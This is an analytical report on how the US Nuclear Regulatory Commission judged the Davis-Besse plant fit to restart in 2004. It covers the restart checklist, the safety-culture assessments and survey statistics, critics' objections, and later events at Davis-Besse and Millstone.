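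The NRC's Inspector General went further in December 2002, reporting that the staff had allowed the delay of about six weeks largely out of concern for what a shutdown would cost the company (*NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*, an article in the trade magazine ENR). The NRC (2003) called his report "seriously inaccurate and misleading" and argued that the company's agreement to shut down early had made the order unnecessary. According to the NRC's reply to the Inspector General, reducing unnecessary burdens on licensees was one of the agency's performance goals. The staff could therefore legitimately discuss cost, and the dispute is over how much weight they gave it.

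The six weeks probably added little to a cavity that had taken years to form, but the reactor kept running during that time on a thin, bulging lining. The episode also damaged the NRC's credibility as a judge of FirstEnergy. Its staff had accepted the company's assurances about a part of the reactor that nobody had properly inspected, and the agency now had to decide whether to believe the company again.

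### The panel and its checklist

A special NRC inspection team arrived on 12 March 2002, and the agency sent its confirmatory action letter the next day. The company agreed not to restart the reactor without the NRC's approval. On 29 April the NRC announced an oversight panel under Manual Chapter 0350. The panel's charter named eight members, with John Grobe as chairman.

The panel issued its restart checklist on 16 August 2002 and revised it three times. In October it added the containment sump and the radiation protection program. In January 2003 it added the accuracy of the records and reports the company had to give the NRC, and in July the high-pressure pumps. The final list had 31 items, most of them about equipment, programs and licensing. Three concerned the organization directly: whether the company had found the organizational causes of the damage, whether its plan addressed them,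 and whether the plan was working.

The item added in January concerned whether the NRC could believe what the company told it. Inspectors spent five days on it in October 2003, according to the NRC (2004), and the panel later closed it.

FirstEnergy organized its own work into seven "building blocks", which covered the vessel head, the containment building, the plant's systems, its programs, management and human performance, restart testing, and a master list of work to finish before startup. The company replaced the damaged head with an unused one from Midland, a cancelled plant in Michigan, and cut an opening in the containment building to bring it in.

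Every block had an owner, and another manager oversaw each owner except Myers, who ran the management and human performance block himself. The company's quality assessors sampled the work in every block, and outside experts served on some of its review boards. But the company had set up these boards, and no NRC order required their members to report to the agency.

FirstEnergy also produced seven assessments of its management between August 2002 and March 2003. They examined:

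- why the staff had not identified the damage to the head;
- why quality assurance had not caught the failure;
- why the operations department had lost its leading role in keeping the plant focused on safety;
- the capabilities of the engineers;
- the company's nuclear safety review board;
- corporate management;
- what all these causes meant when taken together.

The NRC examined this work in phases.

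| Inspection | Question | Date of report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Had the company found the organizational causes? | 6 February 2003 | The first analyses were too narrow |
| Phase 2 | Had it chosen and begun the right corrections? | 24 July 2003 | Yes, and the wider analyses were now adequate |
| Phase 3 | Were the corrections working? | 27 February 2004 | Mostly, but a decline in survey answers needed explaining |
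| Follow-up | Did that decline stand in the way of restart? | Not yet issued at restart | No |

In Phase 1, the inspectors found that the company had not examined engineering and corporate support thoroughly enough, and had not considered whether its separate failures had common causes. The later assessments filled those gaps. The inspectors also checked every root and contributing cause against the company's list of corrective actions, and the NRC recorded that each cause had at least one. This check did not test whether the actions would work.

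The physical cause remained less certain. The NRC's staff accepted the company's account of how the cavity had formed only as a "plausible scenario", because there was no direct physical evidence of the sequence or speed of the corrosion. The staff decided this was enough for a plant that was getting a new head.

### What closed item 4.b

Item 4.b covered whether the corrections to the organization were effective, and of all the items it was the closest to a test of whether the company was fit to resume.

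A team of six worked on the review from March to December 2003. It included two human factors specialists, the NRC's allegations coordinator, and two outside consultants. According to its report (NRC, 2004), the team examined the methods that the company and its contractor had used to assess the plant's safety culture and then checked the results, but did not try to assess the culture independently. The NRC had guidelines for inspecting an employee concerns program but almost none for the rest of the review, so the team borrowed from international documents on safety culture.

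To check the results, the inspectors interviewed 39 workers, chosen at random from all departments, and 20 supervisors and managers. They read the employee concerns program's files and sat in on staff meetings.

The inspectors also watched the company's managers rate their own organization, and they helped improve this test while relying on it. Managers from 21 groups scored a long list of attributes by colour and combined the scores into an overall result. When the inspectors asked how the scores were combined, the company came up with a simple average. The inspectors objected that good marks on minor matters could then hide a serious weakness, so the company replaced the average with a discussion of each rating. The inspectors also questioned many of the standards for a yellow rating, which the company considered good enough for restart, and the company tightened or defended each one.

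The team's overall conclusion was favourable. The company's treatment of people who raised concerns had improved, although at least some managers did not fully understand or accept the idea. But the team would not recommend closing the item, because workers in several key departments had answered a survey more negatively in November 2003 than in March. At a public meeting on 12 February 2004, the team's leader, Geoffrey Wright, named the departments as operations, maintenance, quality assurance and plant engineering.

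By then the team had already returned for a follow-up inspection, which ended on 6 February. On 8 March the NRC closed item 4.b. It had found the corrections "sufficiently effective" to give reasonable assurance that the failures behind the damage would not recur, and it had found nothing that should prevent a restart.

On 18 February, the panel asked Wright to follow up on whether the company's response to the November survey was effective (Grobe, 2004, *Minutes of Internal Meeting of the Davis-Besse Oversight Panel*). Inspectors returned to that question in a special inspection that finished in August, five months after the approval (NRC, 2004). The NRC had therefore judged the corrections effective before anyone could know whether the latest of them had worked.

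### Declared ready, found unready

The inspectors learned more about the organization by watching people operate the plant. FirstEnergy had hoped to restart in April 2003, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That September it brought the reactor to normal pressure and temperature, without starting it, to look for leaks. The operators made several mistakes, and the company drew up a plan to prevent more.

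The company also had an elaborate procedure for declaring itself ready, which Myers (2003) sent to the NRC in *Submittal of Revision 6 of the Nuclear Operating Business Practice*. Department managers and system engineers had to sign forms. Each shift manager had to confirm in writing that the plant and his crew were ready and that the company had dealt with all the crew's safety concerns. On 23 November the company told the NRC that, apart from a few well-defined jobs, its plant, programs and people were ready for safe operation, and asked for permission to restart. The NRC scheduled the restart meeting for 18 December.

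Seven inspectors spent 8 to 19 December at the plant. Four of them normally worked at other reactors, and two Ohio state officials observed. The NRC (2004) published what they had seen:

- A shift manager had to give up his duties for the day after he misstated the plant's overall risk and the condition of two important systems at the morning meeting.
- Operators preparing the pressurizer, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure, did not know that some of its heaters were unavailable.
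- An internal report on the readiness of the operators had made 20 recommendations, and the company had not properly entered several of them in its corrective action program.
- Some of the corrections adopted after the September test had not worked.

The inspectors also saw good practice, including thorough handovers between most shifts. They made four formal findings, all of very low safety significance, because no safety system had been degraded. But the staff failed to meet their managers' standards so often that the inspectors did not have reasonable assurance that the staff were ready to run the reactor, and the NRC postponed the restart meeting.

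This is the strongest evidence that the NRC's process could end in a refusal. The company had finished its reviews and said it was ready, but it still failed. The result is also evidence that the company judged itself poorly, as it had over the vessel head.

More operating problems followed in late December, and the company changed some of its managers in January, according to the NRC's briefing for the restart decision. A second inspection, from 2 to 6 February, covered the company's response to the events of September, December and the weeks after. The inspectors watched the control room around the clock and concluded that the company had resolved the earlier problems. They had reasonable grounds for this, but the crews knew that inspectors were watching, so five days of good work is limited evidence of how they normally worked.

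The NRC also accepted the corrective action program for restart, along with the company's promises to improve it further, although a separate inspection had found that it still had deficiencies. The inspectors suggested that the panel use an order to require regular assessments by outsiders.

### The approval and the order

The company made its case at the postponed meeting on 12 February 2004, and the panel recommended a restart on 23 February. James Caldwell, the administrator of the NRC's Midwestern region, signed the approval on 8 March. His letter closed all 31 checklist items, though for several he cited inspection reports the agency had not yet issued.

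The NRC issued an order along with the approval, and FirstEnergy had consented to it on 26 February. The NRC said its inspectors had kept finding problems the company had missed, notably in safety culture, the corrective action program and engineering calculations. The premature declaration in November was further evidence of poor self-assessment. The agency acknowledged that the company had improved since then but wanted someone from outside to keep checking.

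Under the order, the company had to hire independent outside organizations to assess its operations, engineering, corrective action and safety culture every year for five years. The first assessments were due by the end of 2004. The company had to give the NRC 90 days' notice of the assessors' identities, qualifications and plans, and submit the results and its response within 45 days of each assessment's completion. It also had to inspect the reactor vessel for leaks during a shutdown midway through the next fuel cycle.

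The shutdown had cost more than $605 million, according to The Blade's *Davis-Besse stirs again* (2004), an editorial in the Toledo newspaper.

### The case for keeping the plant shut

Lochbaum had accepted the outside verifier's conclusions about the work environment at Millstone, but he opposed the restart of Davis-Besse. On 25 February 2004 he and Sandy Buchanan, director of the campaign group Ohio Citizen Action, asked Caldwell to refuse permission, mainly because a federal grand jury was still investigating possible crimes at the plant. They wrote that no nuclear plant had ever restarted in those circumstances, and that the grand jury in the Millstone case had finished its work first.

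The NRC answered that it had reviewed the investigators' results and saw no need for immediate action against the company. It had assigned a manager to watch the investigation for new safety problems, and it would deal with any violations later. The agency was right that punishment for past conduct and future safety are separate questions. But they overlap if people who misled the NRC still hold important jobs. The public also could not see the evidence the agency relied on.

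Buchanan and Lochbaum thought some such people might remain. FirstEnergy had said that 18 people had left or faced discipline. The two critics named nine others who had held key positions in the 1990s and still appeared to work for the company, and asked the NRC to find out what they were doing. In June 2002, Lochbaum's organization had similarly asked how many of the plant's top 20 managers had left. The panel replied in writing that the NRC does not regulate the staffing or structure of a licensee's management. That was the agency's settled position, but it was awkward for a panel that had made organizational effectiveness a condition of restart.

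They also argued that Millstone had needed two more years to reform its culture after reaching the stage Davis-Besse was at. This is hard to test, because nobody measured the two plants on the same scale. But Davis-Besse took about 22 months to go from its first recovery plan to restart approval, compared with about 17 for Millstone Unit 3. Their argument about trends was stronger, because most scores at Millstone had been rising before the vote on Unit 3, whereas confidence in management at Davis-Besse had recently fallen in four departments that mattered to safety.

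The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen wanted the NRC to revoke the plant's licence. Its *NRC Should Revoke FirstEnergy's License for Davis-Besse Reactor* (2004) cited the plant's serious cooling failure in 1985, the delayed inspection of 2001, and weak evacuation plans. The group also criticised the regulator, citing a 2002 survey in which only 53 per cent of NRC employees thought it was safe to speak up within the agency. The survey mattered at Davis-Besse because the NRC had supplied nearly all of the independent checking there, though it is not evidence about FirstEnergy. The Blade, a long-time supporter of nuclear power, shared the concern about the regulator. Its editors believed that FirstEnergy had reformed but were "just not sure" about the NRC.

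The NRC heard its critics, but only informally. It held more than 70 public meetings and answered Lochbaum's questions one by one. Grobe and Caldwell also met Buchanan in December 2003, according to the NRC's minutes. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS) requested a formal hearing, but a licensing board refused, and the commissioners upheld the refusal that August (NIRS, 2004).

Hauter (2004) said in *Davis-Besse Nuclear Plant Shutdown*, a Public Citizen statement of 17 March, that the company was shutting the plant down again barely a day after restarting it because two types of valve had failed. One type could have let radioactive steam escape into the air. She asked why two years of scrutiny had missed the faults, and noted that the valves were not on the NRC's list of concerns.

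The company said it had expected to find some problems, and a gradual startup under constant inspection is partly meant to expose faults that appear only when the plant is hot and pressurized. The company also shut the plant down after finding the valve problems, which it had not done over the boric acid. But Hauter had identified a limit of the checklist. Its items came from earlier inspections and the company's own reviews, so closing all 31 could not show that nothing else was wrong.

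### The same question, a different design

| | Millstone | Davis-Besse |
|---|---|---|
| What held the plant shut | Orders, a 50.54(f) letter and the watch list | A confirmatory action letter |
| Who checked the engineering before restart | Outside firms under an NRC order, then NRC inspectors | The company and experts it chose, then NRC inspectors |
| Who checked the working culture before restart | Little Harbor, under an NRC order | The company and a contractor it hired, then NRC inspectors |
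| Who authorized the restart | The five commissioners, by vote | The regional administrator |
| Outside checks after restart | Little Harbor, until the Commission lifted the order | Annual assessments in four areas for five years |

At Davis-Besse the commissioners received briefings but did not vote on the restart. The panel noted in December 2003 that no formal paper to the commissioners was required or expected beforehand. The decision therefore stayed with the part of the NRC that had supervised the plant while its reactor vessel head corroded. GAO could have provided an outside check, but its 2004 review did not cover the restart decision.

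The NRC's inspectors had a clear advantage over the firms at Millstone because the company neither chose nor paid them. They also showed in December 2003 that they would say no. Their weakness was that the NRC had misread the warning signs at the plant and agreed to the delay, so it had an interest in a recovery that looked successful.

The outside assessors who came in after the restart worked under looser terms than those at Millstone. The 2004 order did not define independence, and the company had to tell the NRC whom it had hired but did not need the agency's approval. The company would also receive each assessment first and have up to 45 days to send the results to the NRC, whereas Millstone's assessors, Sargent & Lundy and Little Harbor, had sent their findings to the NRC and the company at the same time.

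## Measuring safety culture at Davis-Besse, and what such measures can show

The NRC relied heavily on others' measurements of safety culture when it judged that Davis-Besse's organization had recovered. FirstEnergy made most of them and hired the consultancy Performance, Safety, and Health Associates to make the most thorough one. The consultants visited the plant in February 2003 and reported on 14 April, eleven months before the restart. Their method began in 1991 as NRC-supported research. Canada's regulator later used a modified version to assess its licensees, and consultants had applied the method at two Spanish plants.

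### What the consultants looked for

The consultants used organizational psychologist Edgar Schein's model, which divides a culture into three levels. Artifacts are the parts a visitor can see, such as written policies and everyday behaviour. Claimed values are those the organization professes, such as "safety first". Basic assumptions are beliefs that people bring with them or absorb from experience, and often take for granted. Managers can rewrite a plant's policies in a week while workers go on assuming that the schedule matters most, so an evaluator has to compare the levels.

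The team looked for five characteristics, taken from a 2002 document of the International Atomic Energy Agency:

- safety is a clearly recognized value;
- accountability for safety is clear;
- safety is integrated into all activities;
- the organization has a process of safety leadership;
- the safety culture is driven by learning.

These are too broad to measure directly. The consultants divided them into 21 objectives, such as "a questioning attitude at all organizational levels", and linked the objectives to 11 kinds of behaviour, including communication, setting goals and resolving problems. They then collected evidence in five ways:

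- **Functional analysis.** The team read organization charts, restart plans and the company's investigations of the damage, and held some preliminary interviews, to learn who did what and how information moved. It chose the 11 behaviours on this basis.
- **Structured interviews.** It asked for 96 interviews and held 88, each lasting about an hour. Six of the eight that it could not schedule were with operations staff.
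- **Rating scales.** Each interviewee rated the organization on four of the 11 behaviours. This produced about 330 ratings, or roughly 30 for each behaviour.
- **Observation.** Using checklists, the team watched more than 50 activities, including shift handovers, planning sessions and management meetings.
- **A written survey.** The team invited all 830 permanent full-time staff, and 661 of them (79.6 per cent) answered.

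The consultants trusted a finding more when several methods supported it, a principle called convergent validity. An interviewee may flatter the company, for example, but will find it harder to change how a whole meeting runs.

### "Not yet clearly evident"

The report's executive summary concluded that the five characteristics were "not yet clearly evident" at the plant. Its closing summary stated more mildly that not all of them were present.

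Some of the best evidence came from watching meetings. Senior managers did most of the talking when they attended, and junior staff rarely volunteered information or challenged the assumptions behind a decision. People exchanged more information when senior managers were absent. Senior managers told the consultants that the station's managers did not know how to make decisions. When first-line supervisors were asked before refuelling whether the emergency diesel generators were fit for use, they hesitated to answer without consulting someone higher up.

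The senior managers also believed they could change behaviour only through "rapid, continuous, unexpected" action. The consultants thought this approach discouraged people from speaking up and taking responsibility for problems.

In the survey, staff as a whole gave the organization a high score for attention to safety, but managers scored it higher than non-managers did. The consultants had not typically found this difference at other nuclear plants. Many workers thought they were still getting mixed messages about safety and production. Some reported hearing that they should do a job quickly or less completely than they wanted, for example by tightening and testing a valve instead of repacking it.

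Most employees said they had never had a problem raising issues but had struggled to get them resolved. The work schedule omitted the work needed to address more than 1,400 condition reports, the plant's internal problem reports. The plant had also delayed dealing with the boric acid on the reactor head.

The consultants saw good signs too. The company had paid for everything the plant's managers requested for the restart, and it had removed a large internal structure from the reactor vessel to make sure the vessel was clean. Workers were writing more condition reports that criticized management.

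The report set no pass mark, so it did not show how far the plant fell short of an acceptable culture. It also mixed serious weaknesses with small ones, such as missing page numbers in an operations handbook and some roads without pedestrian walkways. A reader could learn what the plant should improve, but not whether it was ready to run.

### The company's own ratings and surveys

FirstEnergy did not plan to repeat the full outside evaluation until the last quarter of 2004, so nobody used the same method before the restart to check whether the five characteristics had become evident. The company relied instead on its own rating system and on shorter surveys.

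The rating system covered three areas of commitment: policy, plant management and individuals. Each area had five to seven criteria, and each criterion had up to 17 attributes, which the company rated red, yellow, white or green. The company held rating meetings in March, the summer and November of 2003, as the plant approached restart. The meetings typically took two to four days.

The NRC inspectors who had made the company stop averaging the scores also doubted how well the system measured change. The company revised the procedure ten times during the inspection, so a better rating in November could partly reflect different rules. The ratings also depended mainly on managers' opinions, and the outside evaluation had just found that managers saw the plant more favourably than their staff did. The inspectors accepted the system as long as staff surveys supplemented it.

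The company's March 2003 ratings closely matched the consultants' findings, but the company had based its rating system partly on the consultants' method, so the match is weaker confirmation than it appears. The inspectors' own interviews with workers that May were a better check, and produced generally the same results.

The plant's quality assurance department also surveyed 88 staff that March. More than 95 per cent believed that management wanted problems reported, and all but one said they would use the corrective action program. About 80 per cent thought that the company resolved concerns effectively. The answers about what staff had actually done were less impressive. Only 43 per cent had compared their work with another plant's, even by telephone, and 42 per cent had never visited a sister plant or another reactor of the same make. The company later judged that too few staff had made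 such comparisons.

The employee concerns program ran its own survey in March and repeated it in November. In the four departments where answers worsened, staff were more negative about whether they could raise concerns safely, whether safety came before production, whether condition reports achieved anything, and how involved managers were. The inspectors thought managers still made decisions without considering the effect on the workforce, and cited that autumn's reorganization of the operating shifts and the long working hours.

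The consultants had warned about the hours in February, when workers told them they had been working 12 hours a day, six days a week, or 10 hours a day, seven days a week, for six months or more. FirstEnergy also failed to enter the consultants' findings in its corrective action program, the system it used to fix problems, until the NRC inspectors prompted it. It did the same with the November survey results. These failures are better evidence about the culture than many of the survey scores, because the consultants had criticized the company for not learning systematically from its own experience.

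The handling of individual complaints had a similar weakness. The employee concerns program received more than ten complaints that workers were being discouraged from writing condition reports. Investigators examined each one separately and substantiated none, and nobody asked whether the complaints formed a pattern. Investigators took the same approach to several complaints about a chilling effect at an on-site contractor. The consultants' survey could not have helped with the contractor complaints, because it covered only permanent staff.

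According to a later NRC letter, the agency concluded from its follow-up inspection that the company had identified the causes of the November decline, had acted on some of them, and had appropriate ways to check the results.

### How far the NRC trusted the outside evaluation

Two members of the NRC's inspection team had taken part in the Millstone recovery, John Beck as the leader of Little Harbor's oversight and Michael Brothers as a vice-president at the plant. The team found the consultants' evaluation well designed and properly carried out. It checked samples of the data against the conclusions and asked workers whether they had expected their answers to stay confidential and whether the interviewers had been professional.

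The inspectors found one clear flaw, that FirstEnergy had chosen whom the consultants would interview. They called this a missed opportunity for independence but thought it had done no harm, since the different methods gave consistent results. That consistency is only partly reassuring, because the interviewees also completed the rating scales, so two of the five methods depended on FirstEnergy's selection. The survey, which didn't depend on it, also showed the gap between managers and staff.

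The consultants' rule for conflicting evidence could also have been a problem. If data from one method disagreed with the others, they would leave it out of the combined results and examine it separately, so the combined results would always show the methods agreeing. The rule apparently had no effect here, because neither the consultants nor the inspectors identified any such data.

FirstEnergy had hired the consultants, as Northeast Utilities had hired the outside verifiers at Millstone, and the plant's return to service was at stake. The consultants still gave an unfavourable verdict and criticized the senior managers who would read it. The inspectors compared the 20 March draft with the final report and found virtually the same conclusions in both, which suggests that FirstEnergy had not softened them.

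### What workers say when a restart is at stake

Workers at a closed plant have a reason to answer culture surveys favourably, because their jobs may depend on the restart. When the inspectors asked their 39 interviewees about this, some 95 per cent said they had felt no pressure to respond positively so that the plant could restart. Of those who gave details, though, 36 per cent described some pressure or said they had overheard comments to that effect. This shows that the first answer was incomplete, but the NRC did not report how many people gave details, so the 36 per cent cannot be converted into a figure for the workforce.

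Other answers had the same weakness:

| Question to workers | First answer | When workers gave details |
|---|---|---|
| Has your supervisor had training on the safety-conscious work environment? | 100 per cent yes | 91 per cent did not actually know |
| Was that training adequate? | 83 per cent yes | 75 per cent did not really know |
| Does your management support the employee concerns program? | 86 per cent yes | 44 per cent did not actually know |

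Many of these people seem to have given the company the benefit of the doubt on matters they knew little about, so they were not necessarily hiding anything. A survey with only yes-or-no questions would have counted their answers as approval. Workers spoke at more length about the frequent changes of management, which they had experienced themselves. About 93 per cent said the changes had affected their work environment, and 77 per cent of those who gave details described harm, such as high turnover and a lack of stability.

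Guy Mendenhall told the commissioners in 1998 that Millstone's employees had learned what to say in interviews. The usual answer to this objection is to compare what people say with what they do. Davis-Besse allowed this comparison on 19 December 2003, when the NRC's culture team gave its generally favourable verdict but the team watching the operators found them unready. AP's *Nuclear plant inspection shows continued operator errors* reported that many of the operators' problems were the same as in September.

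The two results are compatible, since attitudes can improve while operators are still out of practice. But a regulator that looked only at the general verdict on culture would have missed the errors. The November survey was a better guide to the problem, because operations was one of the departments where answers had worsened. This supports repeating surveys and breaking down the results by department, though a single case could be a coincidence.

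Measurements of safety culture also need to be repeated because they go out of date. The consultants called their evaluation a "point in time" snapshot but added that cultural beliefs do not change quickly. Yet survey answers in four departments worsened within eight months. Either the culture changed faster than the consultants expected, or the survey partly measured the mood of a tired workforce. Either way, a good result is weak evidence about the next year.

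### Whether culture scores track plant performance

Accident investigators often blame a weak safety culture, as they did after the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery and the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Such findings cannot show how many organizations had equally weak cultures but no accident. The Davis-Besse consultants also worked with hindsight. They had read the company's explanations of the damaged reactor head before they arrived, so they knew that the organization had failed and roughly why. A fairer test would measure culture at many plants, good and bad, and compare the scores with the plants' later performance.

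For a long time there was little such research on nuclear plants. A review of safety culture studies published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that evidence of a link with safe operation was easier to obtain for chemical plants, and that researchers still had to identify reliable indicators. *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power*, an early validation study from Brookhaven National Laboratory, reported that at one plant a specialized safety culture scale failed to distinguish between groups that should have differed.

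*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance in U.S. nuclear power operations* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) is the largest test among the studies considered here. Two of its authors were NRC researchers and the third was from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body. It used an INPO survey from the summer of 2010, which went to about 100 randomly chosen people at each plant site. Of the 6,333 people invited, 2,876 gave usable answers. They came from 63 sites, 97 per cent of those operating in the country, with an average of 46 per site.

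The researchers reduced 110 survey statements to 60 and grouped them into nine factors, such as management commitment, questioning attitude and training quality. Respondents rated each statement from 1 to 7. The researchers then compared each site's average with 11 measures of performance in 2010 and again in 2011. The table shows eight of those measures. A negative number means sites with better culture scores had fewer problems, and an asterisk marks a correlation statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

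| Performance measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Allegations to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings with causes related to culture | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
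| Worker accidents | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Of the 22 correlations between the overall score and the 11 measures, 13 were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. The correlations are also similar in size to those in other industries, where meta-analyses have found correlations between −0.22 and −0.39 for safety culture and accidents or injuries.

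But correlations of this size are of little use for judging a single plant. A correlation of 0.30 means culture scores account for 0.30², or 9 per cent, of the variation in performance. If both measures follow a normal distribution, the chance that a plant in the worse half for culture is also in the worse half for performance is 1/2 + arcsin(0.30)/π, or about 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. The estimate is also imprecise. With only 63 sites, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.30 runs from about 0.06 to 0.51.

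The site averages hide a great deal of disagreement among people at the same site. The study's figures imply that only about 6 per cent of the variation in people's overall scores was between sites. An average of 46 respondents was still enough to make a site's score fairly stable, but a handful of interviews would not have been.

The researchers also used all nine factors together to explain each performance measure. For nearly all the 2010 measures, the factors accounted for between 23 and 52 per cent of the variation. However, nine factors unrelated to performance would explain about 15 per cent by chance when fitted to 63 sites. After the standard correction for this, the figure for unplanned shutdowns falls from 24 to 12 per cent. The figure for allegations remains higher, at 43 per cent in 2010 and 39 per cent in 2011.

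However, allegations are a less independent test than shutdowns. They come from the same workforce that answers the survey, so allegations and survey answers may reflect the same discontent. NRC inspectors also decide which findings to attribute to culture-related causes, and their impression of a plant may influence those decisions. Unplanned shutdowns and chemical impurities depend less on anyone's opinion, and each was related to culture scores in both years.

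The direction of cause is uncertain even there. A poor culture may lead to shutdowns, but workers may also lower their opinion of a plant that keeps shutting down. The researchers warned that a single survey could not settle this. The 2011 results help because the survey came before them, but they were less consistent than those for 2010. Ratings of training quality, for example, correlated at −0.46 with unplanned shutdowns in 2010 but only −0.09 in 2011.

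Two of the survey's factors suggest that it matters whether workers are asked about themselves or about other people. Personal responsibility, which included statements such as "it is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", had the highest average of the nine factors, 6.54 out of 7, but was unrelated to most of the performance measures. Nearly everyone agrees with such statements about themselves, as Little Harbor's interviewees had at Millstone. Questioning attitude covered other people's behavior, such as whether personnel promptly identify and report conditions that can affect safety. It was among the factors most often related to performance, and its correlation with allegations was −0.41 in 2010 and −0.48 in 2011.

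Morrow and colleagues noted that no established score separates a healthy safety culture from an unhealthy one, and they did not propose one. They surveyed operating plants, where no restart depended on the answers. The study supports using surveys to find weak spots and follow trends, but it does not give regulators a threshold score for letting a closed plant restart.

### The dispute over whether the NRC should measure culture

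GAO argued in May 2004 that the NRC's plant assessments could not adequately detect early signs of deteriorating safety. In its draft, GAO recommended that the NRC develop a way to assess licensees' safety culture, using indicators of their behavior over time and information about their structures and processes. Under this proposal, the NRC would have measured safety culture earlier, while plants still seemed to be doing well.

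The NRC (2004) refused in a letter of 5 May, two months after approving the restart. It said the Commission had decided against evaluating safety culture directly as a routine part of judging licensees, because such evaluations were subjective. It also argued that getting involved in a company's culture and structure would mean managing it, which was not a regulator's job.

The charge of subjectivity had some basis. The Davis-Besse consultants had no pass mark, and the inspectors and the company had argued over what deserved a yellow rating. But the NRC had just used this kind of evidence in a restart decision, and its restart order required more such evidence. Its position was consistent only because it objected to using these measures routinely. In practice, the agency would examine a licensee's culture closely only after something had gone badly wrong.

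The NRC also told GAO that it already had adequate ways to evaluate how well licensees managed safety. It listed inspections of employee concerns programs, its own allegation program, enforcement of the rules against retaliation, and checks on the safety-conscious work environment. These mainly concern whether workers can speak up, so they could have missed the trouble at Davis-Besse, which lay more in what managers did with reports of problems. The NRC added that it was acting on its own task force's recommendations to improve its ability to evaluate safety management.

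GAO stood by its recommendation. The NRC later changed how it addressed safety culture when overseeing plants, and in 2006 GAO asked it to evaluate whether the changes were working and to publish more information about safety culture at each plant.

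## What happened after the restarts, and how the NRC's rules changed, 1999–2026

Neither Millstone nor Davis-Besse has gone back under an NRC oversight panel since its recovery. Both plants have had new faults, and both owners faced criminal cases over what they did before the shutdowns. The people who judged the companies fit to resume could have caught some of the faults, but others began years after their checks had ended.

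### Millstone under two owners

On 9 March 1999 the Commission approved closing the order on employee concerns. Little Harbor went on making quarterly assessments, which it was to discuss with the company and the NRC at meetings the public could watch. On 9 April Travers told the commissioners that Unit 3 had run acceptably since its startup. Unit 2 restarted in May, after more than three years shut down.

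In September 1999 Northeast Utilities' subsidiaries pleaded guilty to 25 federal felonies and agreed to pay $10 million. Most of the counts were for false statements to the NRC about reactor operators' training, and the rest were for water pollution. Neither of the 1996 orders had required the verifiers to investigate past dishonesty, so this was not an oversight on their part. But the NRC had allowed both reactors to restart before the criminal case was over.

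Workers gave mixed accounts of how Millstone treated them after the restarts. The NRC held public meetings in Waterford on its handling of discrimination complaints, and its *Summary of November 1, 2000 Discrimination Task Group Meeting, Waterford, CT* covers the first. Paul Blanch, a former whistleblower who was still a consultant to the plant, said there that Millstone had not had a high-profile case since 1997, and he credited better communication. Dave Collins, an engineer who had won a discrimination complaint, said he knew 22 people who had filed complaints and none was happy with the outcome. He gave few dates, so some of the cases may go back to the old management.

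Collins was more specific nine months later, when he worked in Millstone's oversight department. He said the plant was now very concerned about discrimination, but many of the issues employees raised sat "on the back burner for many years", according to the NRC's *Summary of August 14, 2001 Discrimination Task Group Meeting, Waterford, CT*. If he was right, Millstone had stopped frightening its workers but still did not act on many of the problems they reported, a failure inspectors would soon find at Davis-Besse. This is only one employee's account, but Lochbaum had told the commissioners in 1998 that he worried more about repairs than about workers' fear.

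By then Dominion Resources was buying the plant for $1.3 billion, under a deal struck in August 2000, according to The Day. Most of what happened there after the sale is therefore weak evidence about the managers Little Harbor had assessed.

In 2014 the NRC found a series of violations. Both reactors shut down unexpectedly in May, and inspectors concluded that operators had failed to take steps that could have prevented it. Dominion had also been slow to find and correct problems with a feedwater pump. Its own review found no common cause and no sign that the safety culture had eroded, but the chairman of the state's advisory council called the violations "at least a yellow flag".

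A more serious case became public in April 2015. According to World Nuclear News' *Dominion institutes corrective actions at Millstone*, the NRC had learned in September 2011 that Dominion's requests to amend Unit 2's licence were incomplete and inaccurate. After an investigation that began that November, the agency listed three apparent violations:

- Dominion had changed the safety analysis report so that it no longer relied on certain pumps in a postulated accident, without obtaining a licence amendment.
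- It had given the NRC incomplete and inaccurate information about those changes.
- It had changed the heat-load analysis for the spent fuel pool, again without an amendment.

The NRC called the first violation wilful. Dominion rejected that word, and its spokesman said the two sides had "agreed to disagree", according to The Day's *NRC reaches settlement with Dominion over apparent violations at Millstone*. The NRC considered the third violation less serious, but it concerned the same kind of calculation that George Galatis had looked for in 1992.

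The NRC and Dominion settled through a mediator, and the NRC issued a binding order on 26 August 2015. Dominion had to assess its program for making plant changes without NRC approval and examine a sample of the changes it had made under that program since 2002. In return, the NRC dropped further enforcement. Connecticut's environment commissioner, Rob Klee, said he was particularly pleased that the order included an evaluation by independent outside experts. As in 1996, the NRC wanted outsiders to look at Millstone's design records, but this time the review was narrower and the reactors kept running.

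If the improper changes date from 2002 or later, Parsons could not have found them, because it finished its audit of Unit 2 in 1999. But one of the three purposes Travers had listed for the audit was to verify that the company had programs to keep the plant consistent with its design records in future. That part of the verdict was a forecast about the area where Dominion later went wrong.

### Davis-Besse after March 2004

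On 17 March 2004, nine days after the NRC approved Davis-Besse's restart, the company shut the reactor down to repair a feedwater valve whose stem had separated from its disc. Mechanics began to remove the valve's actuator while the system was at full pressure, so a clamp may have been the only thing keeping the stem from shooting out. The mechanic who made the clamp did not know it had to withstand that pressure, and no engineer had helped design it. The crew saw a nut moving that should have stayed still, but they loosened more bolts before they stopped.

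In its inspection report, the NRC (2004) rated the valve job a finding of very low safety significance because it had no bearing on the likelihood of a loss of coolant, the availability of safety systems, or fire or flood. The agency judged the company's overall performance during the startup adequate. That was probably fair, but the valve job showed the same kind of weak preparation that the NRC had found among the operators in December.

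The panel stayed in place much longer than the required minimum of one quarter. The NRC's *0350 Oversight Panel for 2004* lists public meetings in April, May, July, September and December of that year, and the agency disbanded the panel in 2005. The NRC had also ordered outside assessments on the day of the restart, and the assessors continued their yearly visits.

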